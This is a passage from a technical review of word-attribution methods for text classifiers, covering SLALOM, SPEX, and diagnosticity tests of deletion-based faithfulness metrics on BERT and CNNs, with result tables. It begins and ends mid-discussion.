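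The argument also depends on texts of different lengths. If the experimenter replaces words with a mask token instead of deleting them, the length stays fixed, and an evenly weighted average over a fixed number of tokens is additive, so the theorem does not rule out additive behaviour under masking. It also does not rule out a good additive approximation for one text and its damaged copies, which is enough to attribute a single prediction. Experiments are needed to measure how far real models depart from additivity.

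### Ten words with known weights

Leemann and colleagues built a dataset in which the true relation between words and label is additive. Each text is a random string of about 15 words from a vocabulary of ten. "The", "we", "movie" and "watch" have a weight of 0; "good", "best" and "perfect" have weights of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5; and "ok", "bad" and "worst" have weights of −0.6, −1.0 and −1.5. The sum of the weights in a text gives the log odds of a positive label, and a random draw with those odds decides the label.

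They trained several networks on this data and then tested them on texts that repeat "perfect". Fully connected networks, which have neither attention nor filters, learned the straight-line relation with some error. BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 gave almost the same output however often the word appeared, and extra layers did not help. The outputs of a four-layer BERT on very short texts show the pattern:

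| Text | True log odds | BERT's log odds |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| worst | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An additive model with separate weights for each position can match the first four rows. The weights are 2.5 for "perfect" in first position and 0 in second, and −2.6 for "worst" in first position and 0.1 in second. But the model then predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", while BERT outputs 0.0. These models had position vectors, and BERT also had a classification token, so the gaps in the proof made little difference here.

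Texts this short are very unusual for the model, since the procedure that generates the training data almost never produces texts of one or two words. In a second comparison, which avoids this problem, Leemann and colleagues generated 10,000 new texts with the same procedure and fitted a linear model to the transformers' outputs. For a one-layer BERT, the linear model's mean squared error was 0.26, against 0.07 for their own alternative to additive models. For a one-layer GPT-2, the errors were much closer, at 0.20 and 0.17.

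They also computed SHAP scores for the repeated "perfect", where each copy has a true weight of 1.5. The scores were about right for the fully connected network. For BERT and GPT-2, they were too high in short texts and too low in long ones, as expected if a fixed output is divided among more copies as the text gets longer. The transformers' scores therefore did not recover the rule behind the data, but they may still have described the models accurately, since the transformers had not learned that rule.

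### A value and an importance for each token

The alternative is SLALOM, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. It gives each token two numbers, a value $v$ and an importance $s$, and predicts the log odds as a weighted average of the values:

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(t_j)}}$$

A token's value is the output it would produce alone. Its importance determines how much that value counts when other tokens are present. Only differences in importance matter, so a further condition fixes the sum of the importances. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but such low importance that almost any other word could override it. For "worst perfect", with equal importances, SLALOM averages the two values and predicts (2.5 − 2.6)/2 = −0.05, close to BERT's 0.0.

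In SLALOM, removing token $i$ lowers the output by

$$\frac{\alpha_i\,(v_i - F)}{1 - \alpha_i}$$

so the effect depends on how far the token's value is from the current output. An invented text of three words, with an output of 2.0, shows what follows:

| Word | Weight $\alpha$ | Value $v$ | $\alpha \times v$ | Output without it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
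| B | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.67 | −0.67 |

Word C favours the predicted class on its own, but removing it raises the output because the other two words favour the class more strongly. In a text with an output of −1, removing C would lower the output, so no single score for C could correctly describe the effect of removing it in both texts.

Deletion tests need one ranking, so Leemann and colleagues combine the two numbers into a linearised score proportional to $\alpha_i v_i$. They start from the effect of slightly reducing a token's presence, $\alpha_i(v_i - F)$, and drop $F$ because it is the same for every token. But the term this removes is $\alpha_i F$, which differs between tokens. In the table, the linearised score ranks A first, although removing B does more damage.

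Because SLALOM averages word values, its output always lies between the lowest and highest values in the text, so two words that are negative alone can never be positive together. It can therefore fail on "not bad," a phrase that DistilBERT had learned, as the previous section described. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases and clauses.

### Predicting a fall and ranking the words

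Leemann and colleagues tested whether SLALOM describes real classifiers better by removing up to ten random tokens from reviews and comparing the predicted changes in output with the actual ones. SLALOM's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the closest competitor, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. LRP and the methods that fit a one-score model had similar errors, which may be close to the lowest possible with one score per token.

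Part of the advantage may arise because SLALOM-fidel, the version that did so well, was fitted to copies of the review with up to five random tokens missing, which closely resemble the test. SHAP's usual estimator gives the most weight to copies with nearly all or nearly none of their words. Fitting a plain linear model to SLALOM-fidel's samples would show how much the second number contributes.

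The advantage disappears on deletion tests. These AOPC scores are averages over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, and higher is better. SLALOM-eff is a faster version of SLALOM that learns from random two-token texts.

| Method | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.854 |
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.866 | 0.687 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| LRP | 0.850 | 0.788 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.663 |
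| Integrated gradients | 0.172 | 0.247 |

SHAP ties with SLALOM-fidel on film reviews and clearly beats it on restaurant reviews. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other because AOPC uses only the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten would leave AOPC unchanged but make every predicted fall ten times too large. Most randomly removed tokens have little effect, so a method can also predict random removals well and still put the few strongest words, which a deletion test removes first, in the wrong order. The shortcut in SLALOM's linearised score may also make it somewhat less accurate on the deletion test.

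Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, measured how badly SHAP predicts the size of a model's response to removal. They masked random sets of words in film reviews, about half of each review at a time, and recorded DistilBERT's score for the positive class. They computed $R^2$ for each explanation's predictions of these scores. An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse than that. Their own method, SPEX, scores combinations of words as well as single words.

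| Words in the review | Best fit with one score per word | Scores for words and pairs | SPEX | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| 256–511 | 0.62 | too costly | 0.76 | −6.77 |
| 1,024 or more | 0.59 | too costly | 0.71 | −17.31 |

SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full text and the fully masked text, but they need not predict the output when only some words are masked. For example, a model might output 2.5 for a text with ten copies of "perfect" if at least one copy remains, and 0 if none do. SHAP gives each copy a score of 0.25. When five copies are removed, the remaining scores add up to 1.25, but the model still outputs 2.5.

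In the same table, one well-chosen score per word accounts for 84% of the variation in the shortest reviews and 59% in the longest, so an additive description is useful but incomplete. These experiments replaced words with the unknown token and kept the text's length fixed, so the unexplained variation can't come from the change in length that the proof relies on. Masking half of a text is also a much larger change than removing ten tokens, and an additive description may do better when less is missing.

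A single score per word can miss meaning that depends on a combination of words. In Kang and colleagues' example "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" turns the output from positive to negative. Methods with one score per word therefore give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although neither word is positive by itself. SPEX instead detects the double negative that the two words form together.

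### Later work for and against additive scores

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, tested whether additive models just need more data. As they fitted a linear model to more masked copies, its accuracy levelled off, while a method that included interactions kept improving. On average over four datasets, including film reviews, the interaction method predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better. It also chose words whose removal changed the output more, so including interactions can help rank words as well as predict how much the output changes.

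Butler and colleagues also found that when a group of words had a strong joint effect, most of the smaller groups made by leaving out one word had strong effects too. That may be why single scores rank words so well in deletion tests, since a word that matters in combination will often matter on its own. Butler and colleagues concede that people find interactions harder to read than a list of scores.

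By contrast, in *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) removed whole sentences from documents that a language model was using to answer a question, and found that linear models were often quite faithful to the results. In one document about Antarctica, two of the 98 sentences mattered, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

The two groups reached different conclusions on the same dataset, HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. When the units were sentences, Kang and colleagues' best additive fits had an $R^2$ of only 0.38 to 0.53. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reported high scores, but they measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, which does not penalise predictions of the wrong size. They also used larger models, deleted sentences rather than masking them, and explained one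 statement of the answer at a time. Any of these differences could favour an additive description.

Researchers still use additive scores for transformers. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) assigns one coefficient to each source of information in the model's input and trains a method to compute these coefficients from attention weights. The goal is to produce attributions for new examples with little computation, and using one number per source helps.

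### Does the argument single out transformers?

Leemann and colleagues present additivity as something that transformers in particular lack, but they did not test a CNN. The mechanism in the previous section suggests that a max-pooled CNN would also fail the repeated-word test. If its filters cover three words, three copies of "perfect" fill one window. A fourth copy adds a second window with the same score, so the maximum does not change, and the same is true of every further copy. In Kim's network, which also has filters of width four and five, the output would be constant from five copies upwards.

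This is reasoning from the architecture, not an experimental result, but it needs no assumption about position vectors because this CNN has none. If the CNN added up its window scores instead of keeping the largest, its pooled values would rise with every copy. The constant output therefore comes from how a network combines its evidence, since averages and maxima both ignore repetition.

The two models should still deviate from additivity in different ways. As in the earlier examples, neutral words can dilute a strong word in an attention average, while distant neutral words leave a max-pooled filter's value unchanged. Opposing words should also combine differently. If "perfect" and "worst" are far apart and activate different filters, the CNN's linear layer adds their contributions, whereas in SLALOM each word dilutes the other.

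Deletion scores may not reveal such differences. Leemann and colleagues also applied SLALOM to a fully connected network that receives weighted word counts and has no attention. SLALOM's deletion AOPC was 0.960, against 0.948 for LIME and 0.802 for SHAP. A high score for SLALOM is therefore not evidence that a model works by averaging. Some limits don't depend on architecture. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

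## Which deletion metrics tell real explanations from random ones on BERT and on a CNN?

An explanation method's word scores should describe a classifier better than random numbers do, even if the description is incomplete. Chan and colleagues used this minimum requirement to test the deletion metrics themselves. If a metric often rates random scores above LIME's, there is little reason to trust its ranking of LIME against another explanation method.

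The study began with the conflict described earlier, in which sufficiency ranked word omission first and LIME last, and the fraction-of-tokens metric did the reverse. Both metrics put integrated gradients second and gradient saliency third. A researcher who used only one metric would therefore have recommended the attribution method that the other ranked last.

### Diagnosticity

Diagnosticity is the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two attributions. Write $u \succ v$ when attribution $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ when the metric $F$ gives $u$ the better score. Then

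$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

To measure this directly, one would need pairs of attributions and the knowledge of which is more faithful, which is exactly what researchers lack. Chan and colleagues settle for pairs in which one attribution is very likely to be better. They produce each pair in four steps:

1. Pick a random text from the test set and run the classifier on it.
2. Pick one of six attribution methods at random and compute its scores. The six are LIME, word omission, two versions of gradient saliency and two of integrated gradients. (The versions differ in how they condense each token's derivatives to one number, by taking either their mean or the length of the vector.)
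3. Give every token in the same text a random score between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the metric for both lists, and count a success if the real attribution gets the strictly better score.

The share of successes estimates the metric's diagnosticity, and choosing at random would succeed half the time. Chan and colleagues made 8,000 pairs for each combination of two classifiers and three datasets, or 48,000 in all.

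Some of the real attributions will be no better than the random scores they are paired with. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of this, and let $W$ be how often the metric still gives the real attribution the better score in such pairs. The success rate is then

$$D_\varepsilon(F) = (1-\varepsilon)\,D(F) + \varepsilon W$$

which differs from $D(F)$ by $\varepsilon\,(W - D(F))$. Both $W$ and $D(F)$ lie between 0 and 1, so the error is at most $\varepsilon$. For example, if the true diagnosticity is 0.80, $W$ is 0.30 and one real attribution in ten is no better than random, the success rate is 0.75.

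The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small. Chan and colleagues assume it is, because the real methods draw on the model's behaviour and random scores don't, but they do not estimate $\varepsilon$. The bound also applies only to pairs of one real and one random attribution. Two real attributions usually differ by less, so a metric could do well on this test and still fail to tell them apart.

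### The classifiers and datasets

The first classifier is BERT-base, which Chan and colleagues fine-tuned on each dataset. The second is a one-layer CNN much like Kim's, but with 256 filters that each cover three words. It uses 300-dimensional word vectors from GloVe, a public pre-trained set.

| | SST | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | film review sentences | whole film reviews | short news items |
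| Classes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Training texts | 6,920 | 25,000 | 120,000 |
| Test texts | 1,821 | 25,000 | 7,600 |
| Average tokens per text | 20 | 193 | 48 |
| BERT's F1 | 0.917 | 0.918 | 0.946 |
| CNN's F1 | 0.804 | 0.864 | 0.919 |

F1 combines precision and recall for each class, and the scores here are averages over the classes. BERT scores higher than the CNN on every dataset, by 11 points on SST but by less than 3 on AG News. Chan and colleagues stopped training each model when its results on the test set no longer improved, so the F1 scores may be slightly too high, but this matters little for evaluating the deletion metrics.

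### Results

These are the diagnosticities in per cent, in order of their average on BERT.

| Metric | BERT: SST | IMDB | AG | Average | CNN: SST | IMDB | AG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 75.4 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 76.7 | 71.4 | 73.5 | 81.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency | 71.0 | 79.3 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 71.5 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| Monotonicity (MONO) | 75.9 | 75.8 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 77.1 | 75.1 | 74.9 |
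| Fraction of tokens | 65.2 | 72.0 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 63.8 | 70.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| CORR | 65.5 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| Most informative token | 14.8 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 10.5 |

Comprehensiveness has the highest average diagnosticity on both models, and sufficiency has the second highest. On the CNN, the top three metrics are within 0.7 points of one another. With 8,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.5 points for a diagnosticity near 75% and about 0.3 for the average over three datasets, so the CNN results don't show which of the three is best. MONO has the highest score in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, and comprehensiveness has the highest in the other three.

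The metrics rank almost the same on BERT and the CNN, even though the two models process text differently. The same three metrics rank highest on both, the most-informative-token metric ranks last on both, and only CORR and the fraction-of-tokens metric swap places.

Even the best average, 76.7%, means that random scores did at least as well as the real attribution in almost one pair in four, so a metric with this average is weak evidence about any single explanation. Some of these cases are due to luck. Random scores sometimes put the decisive word in a 20-word sentence near the top, so even a perfect metric would probably score below 100%.

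A metric is much more reliable when averaged over many texts than on a single text. If it ranks the real explanation above the random one in 76% of pairs and its errors are independent, random explanations have a negligible chance of scoring better on most of 100 texts. Chan and colleagues name two uses for faithfulness metrics: comparing methods by their average scores and picking out individual unfaithful explanations. Their results support the first much better than the second.

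### Ties and decision flips

The most-informative-token metric scores far below the 50% of a coin toss because ties don't count as successes. Its value is 1 if deleting the token flips the prediction and 0 if not, so the real and random attributions tie at 0 when neither deletion flips it. The low score therefore doesn't mean that random attributions usually get the higher value.

The flip rates in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) show how much this matters. On SST sentences, with a classifier based on RoBERTa, deleting LIME's top word flipped 25.5% of predictions, and deleting a random word flipped 3.4%. If the two events were independent, pairs of LIME and random scores would divide as follows:

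- LIME's deletion alone flips the prediction in 24.6% of pairs.
- The random deletion alone flips it in 2.5%.
- The remaining 72.9% are ties.

Diagnosticity would be 24.6% because most pairs tie, although LIME wins 91% of the rest. If each tie counted as half a success, it would be 61%. The metric therefore seldom distinguishes two attributions, but it is usually right when it does. Over a whole test set, a flip rate of 25.5% is easy to tell from one of 3.4%. Chan and colleagues reject the metric because its diagnosticity is below 10% on average. That low score is a good reason not to use the metric on single texts, but it doesn't show that averages over a test set are misleading.

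The same effect appears in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), which adapts diagnosticity to explanations that a language model writes in ordinary sentences. One of its metrics replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and checks whether the answer changes. On a fact-checking task, this metric had a diagnosticity of 0.8%, which rose to 82.4% when Zaman and Srivastava instead measured the change in the answer's probability. All four metrics tested in both forms did better with probabilities on all four tasks. They conclude that continuous metrics are more diagnostic, but part of the gain comes from counting ties as failures.

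The fraction-of-tokens metric takes many values, so it ties less often. It has a different weakness, which Chan and colleagues trace to the class the model gives an empty text. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels an empty text "negative". If it labels a review "positive", the prediction must flip at some point as words are deleted, whatever their order. If it labels a review "negative", the prediction starts and ends at the same class, and it flips only if the classifier labels some partial text "positive". When neither the real nor the random order produces such a text, both attributions score 1 and tie.

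This bias probably isn't the main reason for the metric's low scores. In a two-class dataset with balanced predictions, about half of the texts share their class with the empty text. In AG News, which has four roughly equally common classes, only about a quarter do. If the bias were the main reason, the metric should do better on AG News, but its lowest score on the CNN, 57.6%, is on that dataset.

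Class effects also occur in time series. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) tested five attribution methods on four datasets and found that altering the input can work much better as a test for some classes than for others. The alterations that worked best overall often showed the largest differences between classes. Reporting deletion scores separately for each predicted class would reveal any such pattern in text classifiers that an average over the test set hides.

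### What the metrics cost

Nearly all of the computing time goes on running the classifier on damaged texts, so Chan and colleagues measure cost by the number of runs. For a text of $n$ tokens, the average numbers were:

| Metric | Runs per text | SST | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness | at most 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | at most 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
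| Fraction of tokens | 1 to $n$ | 9.3 | 78.7 | 30.0 |
| CORR | $n$ | 20.3 | 193.1 | 47.7 |
| MONO | $n$ | 20.3 | 193.1 | 47.7 |

Scoring one attribution method on all 25,000 IMDB test reviews takes 125,000 model runs with comprehensiveness and 4.8 million with MONO. MONO is about as diagnostic as sufficiency, so Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency over it because both take less computation. They put diagnosticity first, and would accept a faster but less diagnostic metric only when hardware or time is short.

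The fraction-of-tokens row also shows how much of a text this metric deletes, because the metric stops at the first flip and the number of runs equals the number of deletions. On average, it deleted about 46% of a text's tokens on SST, 41% on IMDB and 63% on AG News, including texts whose prediction never flipped. The metric therefore often depends on how the model responds to a text with around half its words missing.

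### Does contextual encoding explain BERT's results?

On BERT, comprehensiveness tells real explanations from random ones better than sufficiency does on all three datasets. Chan and colleagues attribute this to contextual encoding, because removing the important tokens alters the context of all the others, which is likely to change BERT's output dramatically. They did not test this explanation experimentally, and their CNN results count against part of it. The table gives comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, in percentage points.

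| Dataset | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| SST | +4.35 | −0.15 |
| IMDB | +1.11 | −2.45 |
| AG News | +3.81 | +3.76 |

On AG News, the CNN has the same order as BERT and almost exactly the same gap, although its word vectors don't depend on context. The pattern can therefore occur without contextual encoding.

BERT's own gaps differ in how secure they are. If the two metrics' errors are independent, a gap has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The gaps on SST and AG News are clear, but the one on IMDB is less than two standard errors and could be chance. (Both metrics grade the same pairs, so their errors probably overlap, which would make the standard error smaller. On the other hand, 8,000 draws from 1,821 SST sentences repeat many texts, and one training run per model leaves out the variation between runs.)

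The explanation also has a logical problem, because sufficiency disturbs the context even more than comprehensiveness does. At the 20% level, comprehensiveness deletes a fifth of the text and sufficiency deletes the other four fifths. If disturbing the context made a metric diagnostic, sufficiency should be the more diagnostic of the two.

A large change in output does not by itself raise diagnosticity, because deleting random words from BERT's input also alters the context. Diagnosticity rises only if deleting the top words of a real attribution changes the output more than deleting random ones. Context changes could explain such a difference if, for example, important words shape the vectors of other words more than unimportant ones do. That is plausible for a word like "not", but Chan and colleagues did not measure it.

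The models still differ on sentiment. Compared with the CNN, BERT shifts the gap towards comprehensiveness by 4.5 points on SST and 3.6 on IMDB, but by almost nothing on AG News. Contextual encoding might matter more for sentiment, where words often modify one another, than for news topics, where a single name can determine the class. But comparing two models can't separate this possible cause from the other differences between them. BERT has twelve layers instead of one, and its pre-training gave it far more information than GloVe vectors contain. It is also much more accurate than the CNN on sentiment but only slightly more accurate on news, so the difference in accuracy follows the same pattern as the shift in the gap.

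Results from other transformers are mixed. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) measured diagnosticity for BERT and two related models on four datasets. Comprehensiveness scored higher than sufficiency on three of them. On the fourth, a set of medical trial summaries, sufficiency scored higher, 34.4% to 31.5%, even though the model used there, SciBERT, also encodes every token in context.

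A direct test would change only the contextual encoding, for example by training a small transformer and a CNN from scratch on the same word vectors, with the same depth and similar accuracy. Another approach is to fix BERT's attention weights at their values for the original text, then delete words and see whether the advantage of comprehensiveness shrinks. This would be a partial test, since an altered token would still pass its changed value on to other tokens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) uses fixed weights of this kind in one of its two evaluation settings for large language models.

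### Why CORR does better on the CNN

CORR differs most between the two models. It deletes one token at a time and compares each fall in probability with the token's score. It averages 71.0% on the CNN and 66.9% on BERT.

This fits the local effects of deletion in a one-layer CNN, where each fall in score mostly reflects the deleted word and its neighbours. Gradient saliency is also local, because max-pooling passes derivatives back only to words in the windows it selects. In BERT, deleting any word slightly changes every vector, so the falls also vary for reasons that have little to do with the word's importance.

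The CNN's advantage also shrinks as texts get longer, from 6.7 points on SST (20 tokens per text) to 4.6 on AG News (48) and 0.9 on IMDB (193). Max-pooling might explain this too. A long review contains more windows that score nearly as high as the top one, so when a deletion removes the top window, max-pooling selects another with a similar score. The probability then falls only slightly, however high the deleted word's explanation score is. However, this account came after the results and rests on only three datasets. BERT may also be more confident in its predictions, in which case single deletions would cause only tiny changes in probability, which are harder to match with explanation scores.

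Word omission, one of the six real methods, gets a perfect 1 on CORR by construction. If it therefore won all its pairs, which make up about a sixth of the total, the other five methods beat random scores in about 65% of pairs on the CNN and 60% on BERT. CORR still separates real from random scores better on the CNN, but it is a weaker metric on both models than the published averages suggest.

### Real methods that also delete words

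LIME and word omission both score words by removing them, much as the deletion metrics do. Together they supply a third of the real attributions, so a metric's high diagnosticity may partly reflect this similarity.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) showed that a deletion metric can favour explanation methods that remove words the same way it does. They compared word omission with input marginalisation, which replaces each word with likely alternatives from BERT instead of deleting it. Their metric removes words in order of importance and averages the remaining probability of the predicted class, so lower is better. On SST-2, a version of SST that also includes phrases, word omission scored 0.424 and input marginalisation 0.473. When the metric replaced words with BERT's suggestions instead of deleting them, input marginalisation scored better, with 0.492 against 0.507.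 The ranking also reversed on a second dataset. Pham and colleagues say that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle.

Such a result is arguably not a bias if users want to know what happens when words disappear, since deleting words is a sensible way to find out. In that case, though, the metric measures how well an attribution predicts the effects of deletion, and success in the diagnosticity test shows only that the metric can identify attributions that predict those effects.

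Zhao and Aletras avoided the overlap by using only attention weights, attention weights scaled by their gradients, and three gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients. On average, the real attribution beat random scores in 39.4% of pairs on comprehensiveness and 34.9% on sufficiency, and tied or lost in the rest. Comprehensiveness exceeded 50% in three of the 20 combinations of method and dataset, and sufficiency in none.

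The choice of explanation methods can't account for the whole difference from Chan and colleagues' results. Both studies used BERT-base on SST and AG News. Comprehensiveness had diagnosticities of 75.4% on SST and 74.2% on AG News in the first study, but 40.9% and 41.6% in the second. Even if it ranked LIME and word omission above the random explanation in every pair in the first study, it must have ranked the saliency and integrated-gradient attributions above the random one in at least 63% of their pairs on SST and 61% on AG News.

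Part of the remaining difference may come from the metrics. Zhao and Aletras count any rise in probability as a fall of zero, which can create ties. They also divide by the fall in probability for an all-zero input, so the score is undefined when that fall is zero. The two studies also tested some different explanation methods. In Zhao and Aletras's study, integrated gradients, which both studies used, reached 53.5% on SST, while multiplying each input by its gradient reached 39.4%. Nobody has rerun either study with the other's settings, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

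Zhao and Aletras mostly blame the metrics. In one medical abstract, a real attribution's top tokens included many repetitions of the drug name "aliskiren" and of words such as "in" and "from". The words ranked highest by random scores were more varied, and removing them lowered the probability slightly more. But the attribution might simply have been a poor guide to which words the model needed together. Diagnosticity can't distinguish a bad metric from bad attributions, because it assumes that real attributions are better than random ones. If most of them were not, $\varepsilon$ would be above one half and the error bound would be nearly useless.

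Diagnosticity also depends on how much text a metric deletes. When Zhao and Aletras tried different cut-offs on SST and AG News, diagnosticity first rose and then fell as the share of selected tokens grew. A large random selection is likely to include the important words too, so the real attribution has a smaller advantage. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency average over five cut-offs, and the 50% level probably does little to separate real scores from random ones on short texts.

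### How much does beating random scores prove?

A metric could reach a high diagnosticity without measuring faithfulness. The random scores always lie between 0 and 1, whereas word omission and LIME often produce negative scores. A metric that only checked for negative scores, without using the classifier, would do very well at telling these explanations from random ones. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid this flaw because they use only the order of the scores, but CORR and MONO use their values.

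Huang and Chan found that random scores beat six established attribution methods on a variant of sufficiency that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, on IMDB reviews. Random scores got 0.132 and the six methods got between 0.032 and 0.089, where higher is better. The random scores did better simply because they left more of the review intact, keeping 80 words on average while the six methods kept between 8 and 21.

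When Huang and Chan made every method keep the same expected number of words, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models in their main comparison. Under the same constraint, random scores still beat three of eight real methods on comprehensiveness for one model and two for the other. Ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency already delete the same number of tokens for every attribution, which helps when testing attributions against random scores.

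MONO can penalize an attribution for ranking words correctly, and a high diagnosticity can hide this. The metric rewards a steady rise in probability as words are restored, starting with the lowest-scoring ones. Those words are often evidence against the prediction, so under a correct ranking the probability falls before it rises. When Zhou and Shah tested a close relative of MONO, random scores had a correlation of 0.599, higher than every real method (0.342 to 0.521). They argue that the metric is not a good measure of explanation quality.

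Chan and colleagues nevertheless found that MONO gave real attributions the better score in about three quarters of pairs. The results might differ because Zhou and Shah correlate the probabilities with each word's rank, which weights every word equally, while MONO uses the scores themselves, so a few very large scores can dominate the correlation. Another difference is that some real methods in Chan and colleagues' pool give no negative scores, but Zhou and Shah found that ranking words by the absolute value of their scores barely changed their result.

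*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, by Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), shows how to raise a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores dramatically without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test inputs. The method works because texts with words removed look different from complete texts. Diagnosticity compares two attributions for the same unmodified model, so it doesn't test whether a metric can be manipulated this way.

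*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) proposes testing whether a metric's scores stay stable under minor noise and whether they react to severe disruption, such as randomness. Diagnosticity resembles the second test but doesn't measure stability under noise. A metric could rate real explanations above random ones in 75% of pairs and still change its ranking of two real methods after a trivial change to the input.

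A more demanding test would replace the random scores with something that looks like a real explanation. Zaman and Srivastava did this for written explanations by editing facts in a language model. When asked "Is Rihanna a singer?", one model answers no because it was edited to treat her as a researcher, and another answers no because it was edited to treat her as a lawyer. Both explanations are coherent and support the same answer, but each is faithful to only one of the models. No metric they tested was significantly better than chance in all eight combinations of four tasks and two language models. The most reliable metric, which paraphrases the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, scored above 50% in all eight, but significantly so in only five.

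Those metrics differ from token deletion, and some of the edits may have failed. On one task, the edited model gave the supposedly faithful explanation the higher probability in less than half of the cases. The results therefore don't show that comprehensiveness would do no better than chance at telling faithful explanations from plausible but unfaithful ones. But a metric's success against random scores can't rule that out either. For future work, Chan and colleagues suggest testing the metrics on a transparent model, such as a linear regression, whose true contributions are known. One could then make the unfaithful attribution as close to the faithful one as the test requires.

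## Do the same explanation methods score best on every architecture?

Researchers often test an attribution method on one kind of network and then use it on others. This is safe only if the best methods stay the best when the network changes. Three studies from 2019 to 2021 compared methods on several text classifiers, and each found that the rankings were only partly the same across classifiers. In the two studies that include BERT, its ranking differs from those of the other networks. The rankings for CNNs and recurrent networks are mostly similar, even though recurrent networks, like BERT, encode context.

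### Nine attribution variants on three networks

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, made the first broad comparison. They trained three kinds of classifier, each from five random seeds, and averaged the results:

- a CNN with max-pooling, much like Kim's, that starts from GloVe word vectors;
- an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads the tokens one after another and carries a running summary, here in both directions;
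- BERT-base.

The experiments used three datasets with short or very long texts. In e-SNLI, the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The second dataset consists of tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. The third is a set of long film reviews. It appears as IMDB in the paper's results, but it is different from and much smaller than the usual IMDB dataset.

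| | e-SNLI | Tweets | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per text | 27 | 21 | 835 |
| Test texts | 9,824 | 2,748 | 199 |
| BERT's F1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| CNN's F1 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| LSTM's F1 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The nine variants come from six methods. Three remove words: LIME, occlusion (which replaces the omitted token with a zero) and Shapley value sampling (which estimates SHAP scores from random samples). The other three use gradients: saliency, input × gradient (the derivative multiplied by the embedding) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative values when passing the gradient back through certain layers). Each gradient method has two versions, because a token's vector can be reduced to either its length (the L2 norm) or its mean.

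The faithfulness test masked 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, highest-scored first, and measured performance on the whole test set at each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A lower score is better because performance should collapse early if the attribution found the right words. Unlike comprehensiveness, this test compares predictions with the correct labels.

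| Method | e-SNLI: BERT | CNN | LSTM | Tweets: BERT | CNN | LSTM | Films: BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient, norm | 37.1 | 31.6 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 36.8 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 36.0 |
| Saliency, norm | 38.0 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 49.1 | 49.0 | 36.2 |
| Guided backprop., norm | 38.0 | 34.2 | 38.2 | 39.3 | 35.6 | 37.2 | 49.5 | 49.8 | 35.9 |
| Saliency, mean | 38.0 | 34.3 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 49.3 | 49.6 | 36.0 |
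| LIME | 48.1 | 56.2 | 51.9 | 42.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 59.1 | 44.4 |
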